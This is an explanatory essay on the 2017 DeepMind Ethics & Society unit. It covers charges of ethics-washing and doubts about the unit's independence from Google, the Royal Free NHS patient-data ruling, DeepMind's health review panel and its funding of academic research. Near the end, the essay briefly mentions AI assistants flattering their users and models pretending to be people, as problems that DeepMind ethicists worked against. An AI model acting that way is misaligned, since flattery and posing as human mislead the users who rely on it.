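# Criticism of DeepMind Ethics & Society: the charge of ethics-washing and the doubts about its independence from Google

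## What was DeepMind Ethics & Society, and what was it accused of?

DeepMind Ethics & Society was a research unit on the social effects of artificial intelligence (AI). DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, opened it in October 2017. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded the laboratory in 2010 to build general-purpose AI, and Google bought it in January 2014. By 2017 DeepMind was famous for AlphaGo, which had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In Britain it was also known for a deal with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust in the National Health Service (NHS), which had given it the records of about 1.6 million patients. Three months before the unit opened, the British data protection regulator found that the Royal Free had broken the law by handing over the records.

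Critics complained almost immediately that the unit served to protect DeepMind's reputation, and that a unit inside a Google company could not be independent of Google.

### The unit as DeepMind announced it

In *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, the unit's two leaders, Legassick and Harding (2017), wrote that it aimed "to help technologists put ethics into practice" and to help society foresee and steer the effects of AI. They started from the premise that all uses of AI should stay under meaningful human control and serve socially beneficial ends, and argued that working out what this means in practice takes research. They praised existing work such as Julia Angwin's study of racism in criminal justice algorithms, which had found that software in American courts wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants.

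The unit started with about eight DeepMind employees, and DeepMind planned to have around 25 within a year, according to *DeepMind's new AI ethics unit is the company's next big move* (Temperton, 2017) in Wired UK. The company had spent 18 months preparing the launch. Both leaders came from inside or close to the business. AI Business' *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group* (2017) describes Sean Legassick as a policy adviser to DeepMind, and Verity Harding as a former DeepMind policy manager and former special adviser to Nick Clegg, once Britain's deputy prime minister. Temperton describes Harding's earlier job as policy manager for Britain and the EU at Google.

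The unit also included six unpaid outside advisers, whom DeepMind called fellows. Temperton names the economists Diane Coyle and Jeffrey Sachs, the climate diplomat Christiana Figueres, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of very capable AI. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* (2017) names a fifth, James Manyika, chair of the McKinsey Global Institute. Neither article names the sixth.

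DeepMind described the fellows' role loosely. *Artificial intelligence, ethics and public confidence*, which the Nuffield Council on Bioethics posted within days of the launch (its website now dates the post 2023), quoted a passage saying that the fellows would help provide "oversight, critical feedback and guidance" for the unit's research strategy. That oversight covered the unit's research programme, not DeepMind's products. Legassick and Harding wrote only of "advice and guidance". Coyle told Temperton that the job meant reviewing research, joining workshops and giving feedback, which is the work of an academic adviser.

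The unit also had nine partner institutions, according to Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups*. They included the AI Now Institute at New York University and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, according to The Verge's *DeepMind launches new research team to investigate AI ethics* (2017). Temperton adds the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, and says the unit would work closely with the Partnership on AI, a consortium DeepMind had helped found with Google, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft and IBM. DeepMind's later description of the unit, in *We want AI to benefit the world, so we must be thoughtful*, mentions support for public discussions and citizens' juries on AI ethics, which the Royal Society and another British body, the RSA, carried out.

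DeepMind sorted the research into six themes, which Temperton lists. In plain terms they were:

- whether AI systems treat people fairly, protect their privacy and are open to inspection
- what AI does to the economy
- who governs AI and who answers for what it does
- how to keep the risks of AI in check
- which moral values AI should reflect
- how AI could help with global problems

The research areas of DeepMind Ethics & Society included algorithmic bias, the future of work and lethal autonomous weapons. The unit planned to start publishing in early 2018 and to put all its research online in full.

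Five principles were to guide the work. Digital Watch's *DeepMind launches Ethics & Society Unit* lists them by name, and Science Trends' *Google's DeepMind Launches AI Ethics Research Unit* explains what each involved:

1. Social benefit: developers should build AI in ways that serve societies around the world and the environment.
2. Rigorous and evidence-based: the unit would open its research to peer review and criticism.
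3. Transparent and open: the unit would say whom it worked with and on what, would attach no conditions to its grants, and would not try to influence the results of studies it commissioned.
4. Diverse and interdisciplinary: the research would draw on many disciplines and points of view.
5. Collaborative and inclusive: the unit would support academic and public debate and let outside voices contribute.

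These are mostly rules for doing research well. Only the principle of social benefit is directly about how to build AI, and it is the vaguest. The promise of openness was also limited. According to Temperton, DeepMind would always disclose that it had funded a piece of work, but might keep the amount secret.

Accounts differ on how closely the unit would work with DeepMind's engineers. The Verge understood that its researchers would work in parallel to the product staff and would not help build products. SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google’s DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017) expected it to write ethical guidelines for DeepMind's work. Suleyman, who spoke for the company at the launch, told Temperton that DeepMind needed anthropologists, sociologists and specialists on bias in-house, where they could give feedback to research and software teams. He argued that reading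 an outsider's published paper does not have the same effect. This is the best reason DeepMind gave for putting the unit inside the company. It rests on the claim that insiders would have more influence, but none of the announced principles covered what would happen if the unit's researchers objected to something DeepMind was doing.

### Three bodies that were not the unit

Press coverage often confused the unit with other ethics bodies at DeepMind and Google. Science Trends reported that a panel including Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, would review the unit's conclusions, but this appears to be the panel that reviewed DeepMind's health work. Quartz had to delete a sentence suggesting that nobody knew how DeepMind's NHS projects were reviewed for ethics, because that panel had existed since February 2016. Silicon Republic, however, noted that the unit was not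 the ethics board Google had promised when it bought DeepMind.

| Body | Owner | Year | Meant to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 ethics board | DeepMind, under an agreement with Google | Agreed 2014 | Review: oversee DeepMind's technology, above all any future artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as a person) |
| Independent Review Panel | DeepMind | 2016 | Review: examine DeepMind's health work |
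| DeepMind Ethics & Society (the unit) | DeepMind | 2017 | Research: study the effects of AI on society |
| Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) | Google | 2019 | Advise: counsel Google on responsible AI |

Given these differences, it would be odd to fault a research group for failing to block a product, or to credit it with scrutiny that a different panel carried out.

### Two charges that can come apart

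The charge that the unit was reputational cover rested on its timing and the industry's record. TechCentral.ie's *Google's DeepMind launches ethics unit* (2017) said the announcement would go some way towards repairing the damage the NHS ruling had done to DeepMind's image. Silicon Republic reported that many people had criticised DeepMind for opening the unit only months after the patient data affair. Quartz saw no sign that the unit would look at DeepMind's own work, and placed the launch in a year when large technology companies had made "a big show" of ethics and produced little of value.

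Critics doubted the unit's independence from Google because of how it was set up. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British body that examines ethical questions in biology and medicine, said that a unit inside DeepMind, itself part of Google, would lack the independence needed for public confidence. Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch, whose questions Silicon Republic relayed, asked how a company could stay impartial while paying for research into the ethics of a technology it meant to profit from.

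Either charge can be true without the other. The Nuffield post makes no accusation of bad faith, and even predicts that the unit will be "an important source of knowledge and information". A group can depend wholly on its employer and still do honest work that changes what the employer does. A company could also fund independent scholars without conditions, then use the grants as cover with regulators while leaving its own practices unchanged.

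The charges are still linked in practice. Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, argues in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a special journal issue, that ethical inquiry which a company commissions, funds and keeps in-house will mainly serve that company. Because such inquiry depends on senior management for approval and on the company for money, it is badly placed to deal with serious misconduct. If she is right, dependence makes ethics-washing more likely, but a dependent unit isn't necessarily engaged in it.

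### Ethics-washing, and Wagner's criteria

The charge of reputational cover is usually called ethics-washing, which means showing concern for ethics in order to deflect criticism or regulation, without changing conduct. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, helped to bring the word into academic debate and credits it to a talk that Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge in May 2018, seven months after the unit opened. Wagner argues that companies and governments treat ethics as the "easy" or "soft" option when they are unable or unwilling to regulate, and that a framework offered as a way to go beyond the law can become a way to ignore it. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, argues that companies take up the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid burdensome regulation, and need not alter their practices to do so.

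Wagner's two main examples are DeepMind and the European Commission. Wagner writes that a member of DeepMind's ethics team, speaking at a conference, repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved, accepted no responsibility for the patient data affair, and blamed the British government for it. The story is telling, but it is one critic's account of what one unnamed speaker said on a panel, and it has no bearing on the quality of the unit's research.

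Wagner's more useful contribution is a way to tell serious work on technology ethics, which the essay calls "thick", from the "thin" kind. A thick approach must at a minimum:

1. involve everyone with a stake in the technology, early and regularly;
2. provide a mechanism for independent oversight from outside, which need not be public;
3. make decisions transparently, so that others can see why they went as they did;
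4. keep a stable list of standards, and be able to justify choosing those values over others;
5. ensure that ethics does not take the place of fundamental or human rights;
6. state how its commitments relate to existing law, and what happens when the two conflict.

Wagner concludes that DeepMind had failed to meet many of these, without saying which. The launch documents give a mixed picture. The unit did at least publish a list of five principles, and those on diversity and inclusion go some way towards outside participation. The fellows could comment on the unit's research, which falls well short of independent oversight of DeepMind. DeepMind promised to be open about the unit's funding and findings, but not about the reasons for the company's own decisions. Legassick and Harding's announcement does not cover the relation between ethics and law, though a regulator had ruled on DeepMind's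 largest health project that summer.

A defender could answer that Wagner wrote these criteria for schemes that govern technology, whereas DeepMind had announced a research group, which publishes papers and has no product decisions to make transparent. That is a fair reply for the unit, but it works less well for DeepMind as a whole, because when a company answers doubts about its conduct by pointing to its ethics research, people are likely to ask what governs that conduct.

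### Why motive does not settle it

The charge depends little on DeepMind's intentions, although the phrase "in order to deflect" suggests otherwise. Coyle told Temperton that the people at DeepMind were "sincere" and wanted to do good research, and there is no particular reason to doubt it, but researchers' sincerity does not determine what their employer does with their findings. Green gives the example of Google's own Ethical AI team. Its co-leads, Timnit Gebru and Meg Mitchell, helped write a paper on the harms of large language models, a technology central to Google's business. Google pressed the authors to retract it and later fired both women. Bietti goes further and argues that company ethics work can mislead even when everyone involved acts in good faith, if the company presents it as a cure for problems it leaves untouched.

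A self-interested motive does not prove the charge either. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) sees nothing wrong in principle with a business doing things that make it look good. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft cut back their sales of general-purpose facial recognition after pressure from activists, and that was a real change whatever the companies' reasons. Bietti also criticises "ethics bashing", the habit of treating all talk of ethics as a façade, because it rejects moral reasoning along with its misuse. Bietti still thinks most corporate ethics programmes fail on moral grounds.

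Some recent writers define ethics-washing without reference to intention. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026), a study of how OpenAI talks about ethics, applies the term where ethics becomes a reputational asset instead of a binding constraint. This definition is easier to test in DeepMind's case, because it depends on whether the unit's work ever obliged the company to do something it would not otherwise have done.

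## Was the unit a response to the NHS data row?

People who suspected that DeepMind Ethics & Society was cover pointed mostly to its timing, since it opened three months to the day after the ruling on the Royal Free. By then, though, the row over the patient records and the work of setting up the unit had both been going on for about a year and a half.

### The deal with the Royal Free

DeepMind started working with the Royal Free in July 2015, after clinicians from the hospital approached it. Together they built Streams, an app that alerts doctors and nurses to signs of acute kidney injury, sudden damage to the kidneys with few early symptoms. Streams contained no AI. It displayed alerts from a standard NHS algorithm on clinicians' phones, as the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) explained in its first annual report.

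The hospital signed its first agreement on 30 September 2015 with Google UK Limited rather than DeepMind, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. In October and November it sent DeepMind the 1.6 million records for testing the app. The records identified the patients and went back five years. DeepMind did not publicise the arrangement, and the hospital told patients too little about it.

*New Scientist* magazine first reported the transfer in April 2016. Most of the patients had never had acute kidney injury, according to Digital Health's *DeepMind Health received NHS data on inappropriate legal basis, says Dame Caldicott* (2017). Privacy groups objected to the scale of the transfer, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, opened an investigation.

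The legal argument was about consent. NHS staff can share a patient's records without asking each time if the sharing is for that patient's "direct care", because the patient's consent is implied. The Royal Free relied on this rule, but Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, who advises the government on patient data, thought it did not apply. She explained why to the Commissioner in October 2016, in *The Royal Free Hospital's sharing of data with Google DeepMind* (2016). Streams was still a prototype that no clinician was using to treat patients, so she thought the hospital could not have shared the records for direct care. She also thought that the hospital had made too little effort to inform patients or let them object, and that it should have assessed the privacy risks at the start. The hospital had also shared blood test results from family doctors, which the published contract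 did not cover. Caldicott wanted to suggest that the hospital consider taking the data back.

She gave the hospital the same view of the legal basis in a letter of 20 February 2017, according to Bloomberg's *DeepMind's Access to U.K. Health Data Deemed `Inappropriate'* (2017). Sky News revealed the letter in May. The Royal Free answered that the NHS routinely tests new systems with real patient data, and that no responsible hospital would put an untested system on its wards. That is a reasonable defence of testing with real records, but it doesn't explain why the hospital didn't tell patients.

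### The ruling was against the hospital

On 3 July 2017 the ICO ruled that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. In the regulator's statement, the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), Commissioner Elizabeth Denham said that patients would not have reasonably expected this use of their records. The hospital had breached four of the Act's eight principles, Digital Health reported, including those on fair and lawful processing and on holding no more data than necessary. The ICO could fine an organisation up to £500,000, but it did not fine the Royal Free. It asked the hospital to:

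- establish a proper legal basis for the project and for any future trials
- set out how it would respect its duty of confidence to patients in future trials
- complete a privacy impact assessment
- commission an audit of the trial and share the results with the Commissioner.

None of this was a finding against DeepMind. British law distinguished between a "data controller", which decides how to use personal data and is responsible for it, and a "data processor", which handles the data on the controller's instructions. In her letter to the hospital, which the law firm A&O Shearman quotes, Denham identified the Royal Free as the controller and DeepMind as the processor. Some of the press missed the distinction. Quartz reported that the regulator had found DeepMind itself to have handled the data unlawfully.

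The original paperwork had divided the roles less clearly. Caldicott's advisers thought parts of the published contract read like an agreement between two controllers, which would have made DeepMind more than a contractor. DeepMind and the hospital replaced that contract in November 2016, eight months before the ruling.

DeepMind accepted some blame. On the day of the ruling, Suleyman and King (2017) wrote in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* that the company had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and of the rules on patient data. They said it had built tools for doctors and nurses without thinking of itself as accountable to patients, and should have publicised the work in 2015. "We got that wrong, and we need to do better," they wrote. This was a fairly full admission from a company that the regulator had not ruled against. The privacy campaigners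 at medConfidential were less impressed. They said they had pointed out many of the problems to DeepMind a year earlier and DeepMind had ignored them.

The law firm Linklaters audited Streams for Royal Free London in 2018 and considered its use at the time lawful, with some improvements to make. The regulatory case ended in July 2019 when, according to Royal Free London, the Commissioner accepted that the hospital had done everything it had undertaken to do.

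Andrew Prismall, a former Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of all 1.6 million people. The High Court threw out the claim in May 2023, as City AM's *Court rejects appeal in data privacy class action against Google* recounts, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Prismall's appeal on 11 December 2024 in *Prismall -v- Google UK Limited and another* (2024). Morrison Foerster's *All Class, No Action* explains that the claim failed because not every member of so large a group had a realistic prospect of showing a reasonable expectation of privacy in the records, or a more than trivial intrusion. This left in place the ICO's ruling on the separate question of whether the hospital should have sent the records.

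### What the dates show

As soon as DeepMind announced the unit, several news outlets linked it to the NHS data row. The Register wrote in the headline of *DeepMind now has an ethics unit* that such a unit "may have helped when it ate 1.6m NHS patient details". The suspicion was understandable, since the unit would study privacy and accountability but, as far as Quartz could tell, not DeepMind's own work.

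*Wired UK* and *AI Business*, however, reported that the unit had been in preparation for 18 months, a figure that presumably came from DeepMind. The unit launched on 3 October 2017, so preparation would have begun in early April 2016, the same month *New Scientist* published its story.

The 18-month timeline rules out the simplest version of the charge, that DeepMind came up with an ethics unit after it was embarrassed in July 2017. It is much weaker evidence against the version in which the *New Scientist* story prompted the unit, because "18 months" is a round number and a few weeks either way would determine which came first. The start date also doesn't explain the launch date, since a company can work on a project for a year and announce it when the announcement is most useful.

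Suleyman and King's post of 3 July is one piece of evidence in DeepMind's favour. They listed everything the company had done to improve: a better contract with the Royal Free, published contracts with other hospitals, events for patients, the outside reviewers, and a planned system for logging every use of patient data. They did not mention an ethics unit, although by the 18-month count DeepMind had then been preparing one for more than a year. DeepMind may have been saving the news for a separate launch, but if it had meant the unit as an answer to the ruling, this post was the obvious place to mention it.

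The NHS affair very likely played some part in the unit's creation. Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind's health business, signed the July apology and spoke for the company when the unit opened. But a company that mishandles patient data and then pays for research on privacy may have learned from the scandal rather than be trying to cover for it. The charge of ethics-washing also requires that conduct stayed the same, and DeepMind's conduct towards the NHS changed, starting with the new contract of November 2016. The unit deserves no credit for those changes, which came before it opened and did not depend on it, but they make it harder to argue that DeepMind offered research in place of reform.

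### The panel that reviewed DeepMind's health work

DeepMind also had a good answer to the complaint that the unit would not examine the company's own projects. The Independent Review Panel already examined its health work, the most controversial of those projects. DeepMind had announced the panel in February 2016 together with DeepMind Health, its health division.

Sources disagree about when and why DeepMind set up the panel. Suleyman and King wrote that they had invited the reviewers "long before any regulatory or media criticism", and DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers* (2017) also gives February 2016 as the date. But Research Professional News reported that DeepMind set the panel up in response to concerns about the Royal Free project. The Science Media Centre, which briefs journalists on scientific news, said that DeepMind asked the members to form the panel in June 2016, two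 months after the *New Scientist* story. Both dates could be right if DeepMind announced the panel first and recruited most of it later. But even February was only two months before the story broke.

Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament who ran a research forum at a Cambridge college, chaired the nine-member panel. The other members were Richard Horton of *The Lancet*, the venture capitalist Eileen Burbidge, Mike Bracken, Martin Bromiley, Elisabeth Buggins, Donal O'Donoghue, Matthew Taylor and John Tooke. Suleyman wrote that DeepMind needed people "to yell at us". He chose the members personally, although he had not worked with any of them before.

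On paper, the panel's members had a lot of freedom. They were unpaid, signed no non-disclosure agreement, could speak freely to the press, and saw DeepMind's NHS contracts without redactions. They set their own agenda and only had to publish a report every year. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, whom they could hire without its approval. They spent £59,315 in the first year, and DeepMind agreed to pay the difference. Hetan Shah, who ran the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that other companies with sensitive data should copy the model. Of everything DeepMind set up, the panel came closest to the independent outside oversight that Wagner asks for, though it could only recommend changes and publicise problems.

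The panel published its first findings in July 2017, within days of the ICO's ruling. It had hired a security firm, which found 11 weaknesses in DeepMind's systems, ten of them low in severity and one medium. The panel praised DeepMind for publishing its contracts but criticised the vagueness of the original agreement with the Royal Free. It also thought DeepMind had done too little to explain its links with Google to the public. The panel found no evidence that DeepMind shared patient data with Google, but it expected the suspicion to be hard to dispel.

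The panel had less to say about the 1.6 million records. Peter Wainman, a lawyer the panel commissioned, concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a data processor and had not breached its contracts or patient confidentiality. The reviewers therefore treated the use of records in testing as a matter for the hospital. They had no power to review the hospital's actions and declined to comment further. The ICO took the same view of DeepMind's role, so the advice was sound, but following it meant that the panel did not address the part of the affair that had upset people most. DeepMind had also received the records before the panel existed, so the reviewers could not have objected in advance.

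The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel was more pointed a year later, in its second report (2018). The report set out 12 principles for judging the company, and DeepMind accepted them. The principles went beyond legal requirements and included limits on profit and a commitment to competition. The panel said that DeepMind's work with patients had improved more than anything else, but it objected that DeepMind paid its patient advisers in shopping vouchers, which was hardest on the poorest advisers. The panel still could not tell how DeepMind Health meant to make money.

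The panel's main worry was Alphabet, the holding company that owns both Google and DeepMind. The reviewers asked what would stop Alphabet from ordering DeepMind Health to break its promises. Much of what they admired in DeepMind's conduct was voluntary, and a new chief executive or a decision by the owner could end it. They recommended that DeepMind find ways to make its public promises binding in practice and specify which data could ever pass to other parts of Alphabet. They also questioned a statement on DeepMind's website that patient data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", because a breast cancer project was already going to use Google's cloud storage. The panel saw good security reasons for that, but wanted DeepMind to explain in simple language what "connected" meant.

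A defender of DeepMind could fairly complain that the reviewers were harder on it than anyone was on other NHS suppliers. The reviewers knew this, and wrote in 2017 that much of the NHS still ran on insecure paper records and that some doctors were sending each other scans on Snapchat. But they thought DeepMind's tie to Google justified a higher standard, even if that made the company "a lightning rod for public concerns".

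The panel's independence was less secure by 2018. The reviewers had asked for pay, because the workload was too heavy for volunteers, and had said that pay should come with a more independent way of choosing members. They got £6,157 a year each, but the chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new members, and DeepMind's head of applied AI would have the final say. The panel also agreed to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. Three members, Bromiley, Horton and Bracken, were leaving. Bromiley and Horton were still listed as members in June 2018, but Bracken was not, and the panel gave no reason for his departure.

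### Streams moves to Google

On 13 November 2018, five months after the panel's warning about Alphabet, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google. In *Scaling Streams with Google*, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) gave the commercial reason that Google knew how to build products for billions of users, whereas DeepMind was a research organisation. Google had just hired David Feinberg, a prominent health executive, and wanted to turn Streams into an AI-powered assistant for doctors and nurses everywhere. The team would stay in London under Dominic King, a former NHS surgeon, and the hospitals would keep control of patient data.

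In posts that Packt Hub collected, the legal scholar Julia Powles wrote that DeepMind had repeatedly promised never to connect people's health data to Google and had now announced that it would. "This isn't transparency, it's trust demolition," she wrote. The economist Tommaso Valletti saw a problem for competition as well as privacy.

Whether DeepMind broke its word depends on which promise is meant and how it is interpreted. In May 2017 DeepMind had told Digital Health that Streams data had never been "combined with Google products, services or ads – and never will be". If this meant that Google would not mix patient records with search histories or use them for advertising, there is no evidence that the move broke the promise. But Streams was itself becoming a Google product, and a patient who had read the promise would hardly have expected Google to run the app. DeepMind could have prevented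 much of this argument by answering the question the panel asked in June about what "connected" meant.

In its defence, DeepMind did not move the contracts immediately. It wrote in 2019 that it had given its hospital partners time to ask questions and choose whether to continue, and that it had their full consent. Under data protection law, that consent was the hospitals' to give. The Royal Free signed new agreements with Google Health UK in September 2019, so its partner was again a Google company, as in 2015.

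The panel did not continue after the move. Research Professional News reported that it would be wound up, and in 2019 Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* relayed a Wall Street Journal account of its last months. Members had reportedly questioned how much information they received, how much influence their recommendations had, and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google. Google had discussed restructuring the panel in 2018 before disbanding it.

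## How independent of Google could the unit be?

The Independent Review Panel had outside members and its own budget, and Google still disbanded it. DeepMind Ethics & Society had less protection, because it was a department of DeepMind. For that reason, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics doubted that the unit could win public confidence.

The Nuffield Council was responding to Antony Walker, deputy head of the trade body techUK, who had told a meeting at the Conservative Party conference that Britain needed a similar body for data and AI, to give companies and policymakers impartial advice. The council argued that DeepMind's unit could not do that job, and thought independent advice was more likely to come out of work by the Royal Society, the British Academy and the Nuffield Foundation. The Foundation helps fund the council, so the council had some stake in the matter, but its argument is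 still sound. The argument is also fairly narrow, since a unit that can't be a neutral adviser to the public can still have a good deal of freedom in its research.

### Who paid, who hired and who chose the questions

DeepMind paid for the unit, and Google covered DeepMind's losses. Google later refused DeepMind's request for more autonomy. The launch announcement mentions no endowment or guaranteed budget, so DeepMind could presumably cut the unit's funding at any time.

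DeepMind also employed the unit's staff. Verity Harding's earlier job in Google public policy matters because people in such jobs put the company's case to governments, and one of the unit's themes was who should govern AI. Her time in government may have been a useful balance, but the unit's leadership was not distant from Google.

Outsiders had more say over the research agenda. Legassick and Harding wrote that they had drawn up the unit's principles with the fellows, other academics and civil society groups, and asked for comments on the principles and the research questions. They also hoped to challenge assumptions, "including our own". The themes were broad enough to cover DeepMind's products, but nothing obliged the unit to study those products. As an example of algorithmic racism, Legassick and Harding's announcement cited software in American courts. It did not mention an example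 from Google that Temperton gave in *DeepMind's new AI ethics unit is the company's next big move*, where he wrote that the company's Photos app had labelled some pictures of Black people as "gorillas" in 2015.

### Who could block a paper, and who had to act on it

DeepMind's promise to publish all research online in full was its best answer to the worry that it would hide awkward results. The promise doesn't cover research that managers discourage before it starts, or drafts that they never approve. Legassick and Harding did not say who would approve papers. Google's treatment of Timnit Gebru's paper shows why that matters, although it concerned another part of the company.

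Nobody at DeepMind had to act on the unit's findings or reply to them. The health panel had no binding power either, but it could examine the company itself and publish its conclusions. The unit's launch announcement contains no comparable right to see product plans or report on them.

Of Wagner's six criteria for serious ethics work, the unit came closest to meeting the one on outside participation. Besides the consultation on its principles, there was a public session at the Wired Live festival in November 2017, described in the company's review of the year, DeepMind's *2017* (2017). Joy Buolamwini, who leads the Algorithmic Justice League, and speakers from Human Rights Watch, the arms-control group Article 36 and the British armed forces discussed algorithmic bias and limits on autonomous weapons. The speakers were independent-minded, but a festival session falls far short of the regular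 involvement of everyone affected that Wagner asks for.

The unit did worse on independent oversight and on the relation between ethics and law. Suleyman told Temperton that he wanted AI systems to respect human rights and equality law, but this hope for the technology did not commit the unit to anything.

### What the fellows' freedom was worth

The unpaid fellows signed no non-disclosure agreements. "I can say what I like about anything, anywhere," Diane Coyle told Temperton, adding that no agreement constrained her. This is a good answer to the suspicion that DeepMind was buying silence, because a fellow could criticise the company in a newspaper without losing income.

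However, the freedom to speak is of little use to fellows who lack information, and DeepMind did not promise to show them its products or its dealings with Google. Unpaid advisers also have limited time, as the health panel had found even though its subject was narrower.

Nick Bostrom, another fellow, defended the unit on different grounds. He told Temperton that it would be worrying if only one voice spoke about the ethics of AI, whether a company's, a government's or an academic's, but that many people were doing so. That is a good reason not to fear the unit's influence on the wider debate, but it does not address concerns about DeepMind's own conduct, which outsiders mostly could not see.

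James Manyika's later career gave the critics another argument, because the fellow from McKinsey became a Google executive. When Google merged DeepMind with its Brain research team in April 2023, Demis Hassabis praised his partnership with Manyika, Jeff Dean and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Google DeepMind, 2023). In 2026 Manyika, Hassabis and Shane Legg introduced the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. Manyika wrote one of the essays, *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, with two Google researchers (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026).

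Manyika's case shows that an unpaid adviser can later get a job at Google, though it does not show that he held back criticism in 2017. DeepMind could easily have required a waiting period before fellows took jobs at Google, but the launch announcement did not include one.

### Suleyman's case for ethicists beside engineers

Mustafa Suleyman told Temperton that he expected people to ask "Isn't this just in-housing" and said he shared the concern. He answered that ethicists working beside the engineers would have more influence than outsiders. Coyle added that universities are bad at this kind of work because careers and grants reward people for staying within one discipline.

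Suleyman was proposing to trade some independence for influence. This can be worthwhile, because an outside critic may be free to say anything but not learn about a product until it is on sale. But the trade only works if the insiders are involved with the products before then. If *DeepMind launches new research team to investigate AI ethics* was right that the unit's researchers would not help build them, the unit gave up independence and got little influence in return. Suleyman, however, described the researchers as much more closely involved.

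### DeepMind's money in universities

Paying outside academics was supposed to bring in independent views. The best-documented case is the Oxford Internet Institute, a department of Oxford University, which Williams (2019) investigated for the New Statesman in *How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics*. In 2017 DeepMind agreed to fund a project there on explainable and accountable algorithms. Sandra Wachter led it from January 2018, and the money also supported some of Brent Mittelstadt's work. Williams attributes the funding to DeepMind and does not mention the unit, although funding outside research was part of the unit's job.

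Williams found two papers by Wachter and Mittelstadt on algorithmic accountability, both published after the project began, that did not acknowledge DeepMind's funding. Other academics told the magazine that authors would normally disclose it. When Williams asked the institute for papers that did acknowledge money from Google or DeepMind, it produced four, all written or published in or after April 2019, about when the magazine started its two-month investigation. The timing may be a coincidence, but the institute offered no example from the project's first year.

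DeepMind handled this better than Oxford did. It had described the grant on its website, as the unit's principles required, and it called its support for Oxford "unrestricted donations". The institute replied that outside money did not affect its research, that it listed its corporate supporters online, and that Wachter and Mittelstadt had recently written papers in which they acknowledged DeepMind's funding, criticised the industry and called for stricter regulation. It would not say how much its individual grants from Google were worth.

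Critics of such funding worry more about dependence on the sponsor than about orders from it. Lina Dencik of Cardiff University told Williams that academics are under heavy pressure to find outside money, and Oxford confirmed that in five years it had not turned down any offer from Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple or Microsoft. Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor whom Williams quotes, thinks a university "abdicates its central role" when it takes a company's money to study the ethics of that company's core business. Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues, in *When There's no Fun in Funding*, add that ethicists may be unable to tell when a sponsor is using them for ethics-washing. If so, researchers' own sense of freedom is weak evidence that they are independent.

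Benkler's rule would leave the field to people with other sponsors, and those sponsors have interests too. The Campaign for Accountability, an American group, said in 2017 that it had found 329 public policy papers with some link to Google's money. It later emerged that the group had taken money from Oracle, which was fighting Google in court.

The funding did not produce lasting loyalty, at least in Oxford. In *Expert Comment* in October 2026, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) criticised AI companies that warn of existential risks from their own technology, and argued that the public should demand more from them than promises of economic growth. That was almost nine years after the project started, so it is weak evidence of how freely they felt able to write at the time.

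The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, another of the unit's partners, has since grown closer to the company. Google DeepMind hired the centre's associate director, Henry Shevlin, as a philosopher from May 2026, according to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role*. The centre's director, Stephen Cave, wrote one of the DeepMind Institute's essays. There is nothing improper in such hiring, but a centre whose staff may want to work for DeepMind is not an ideal source of criticism of it.

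### What the unit's research changed

It is hard to say what the unit achieved from 2018 onwards, because DeepMind kept employing ethicists for years and their later work can't simply be credited to the unit. The unit is not known to have examined a named DeepMind or Google product, and neither company is known to have changed a product because of the unit's findings.

The best evidence that ethicists inside DeepMind had any influence concerns Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher from Oxford who joined in 2017. The Guardian profiled him in June 2026 (Baird 2026, *‘There’s this deep mystery of what, actually, is this thing?’*). According to TNW's summary of the profile, *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*, Gabriel argued in 2020 that getting a machine to follow a set of values is hard, but that choosing the values is harder because people disagree so deeply. He and his team later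 wrote a 267-page report on AI agents, in which they treated alignment, or making AI do what it should, as balancing the interests of the AI system, its user, its developer and society. By that standard, an assistant that flatters its user may fail even if the user is pleased.

Some of this work reached Google's products. TNW reports that Google trains its models not to pretend to be people, partly thanks to Gabriel. 虎嗅网's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel：AI发展需哲学视角与伦理框架* (2026), a Chinese digest of the profile, adds that his work on flattery influenced the training of Gemini, Google's main AI model, and that DeepMind staff use the four-way framework. In 2021, Gabriel's team also warned that language models could spread bias and falsehoods and lead people to trust them as if they were human. Google was building such models, so DeepMind's ethicists did address at least some subjects that touched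 the company's business.

This supports Suleyman's claim that insiders can have influence. It is weaker evidence that the unit had influence, because neither summary says that Gabriel worked in it, and the effects on Gemini came years after 2017. DeepMind's other public example is also weaker evidence, because it concerns company-wide operating principles rather than the unit's research. DeepMind (2022) described how those principles shaped the release of AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures.

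Gabriel's work also illustrates the Nuffield Council's point about public confidence. He first opposed making AI systems seem too human, and later accepted that users have a right to choose which risks they take. The later view may well be better, but it also suits a company that sells AI assistants, and people outside DeepMind cannot check whether that influenced him.

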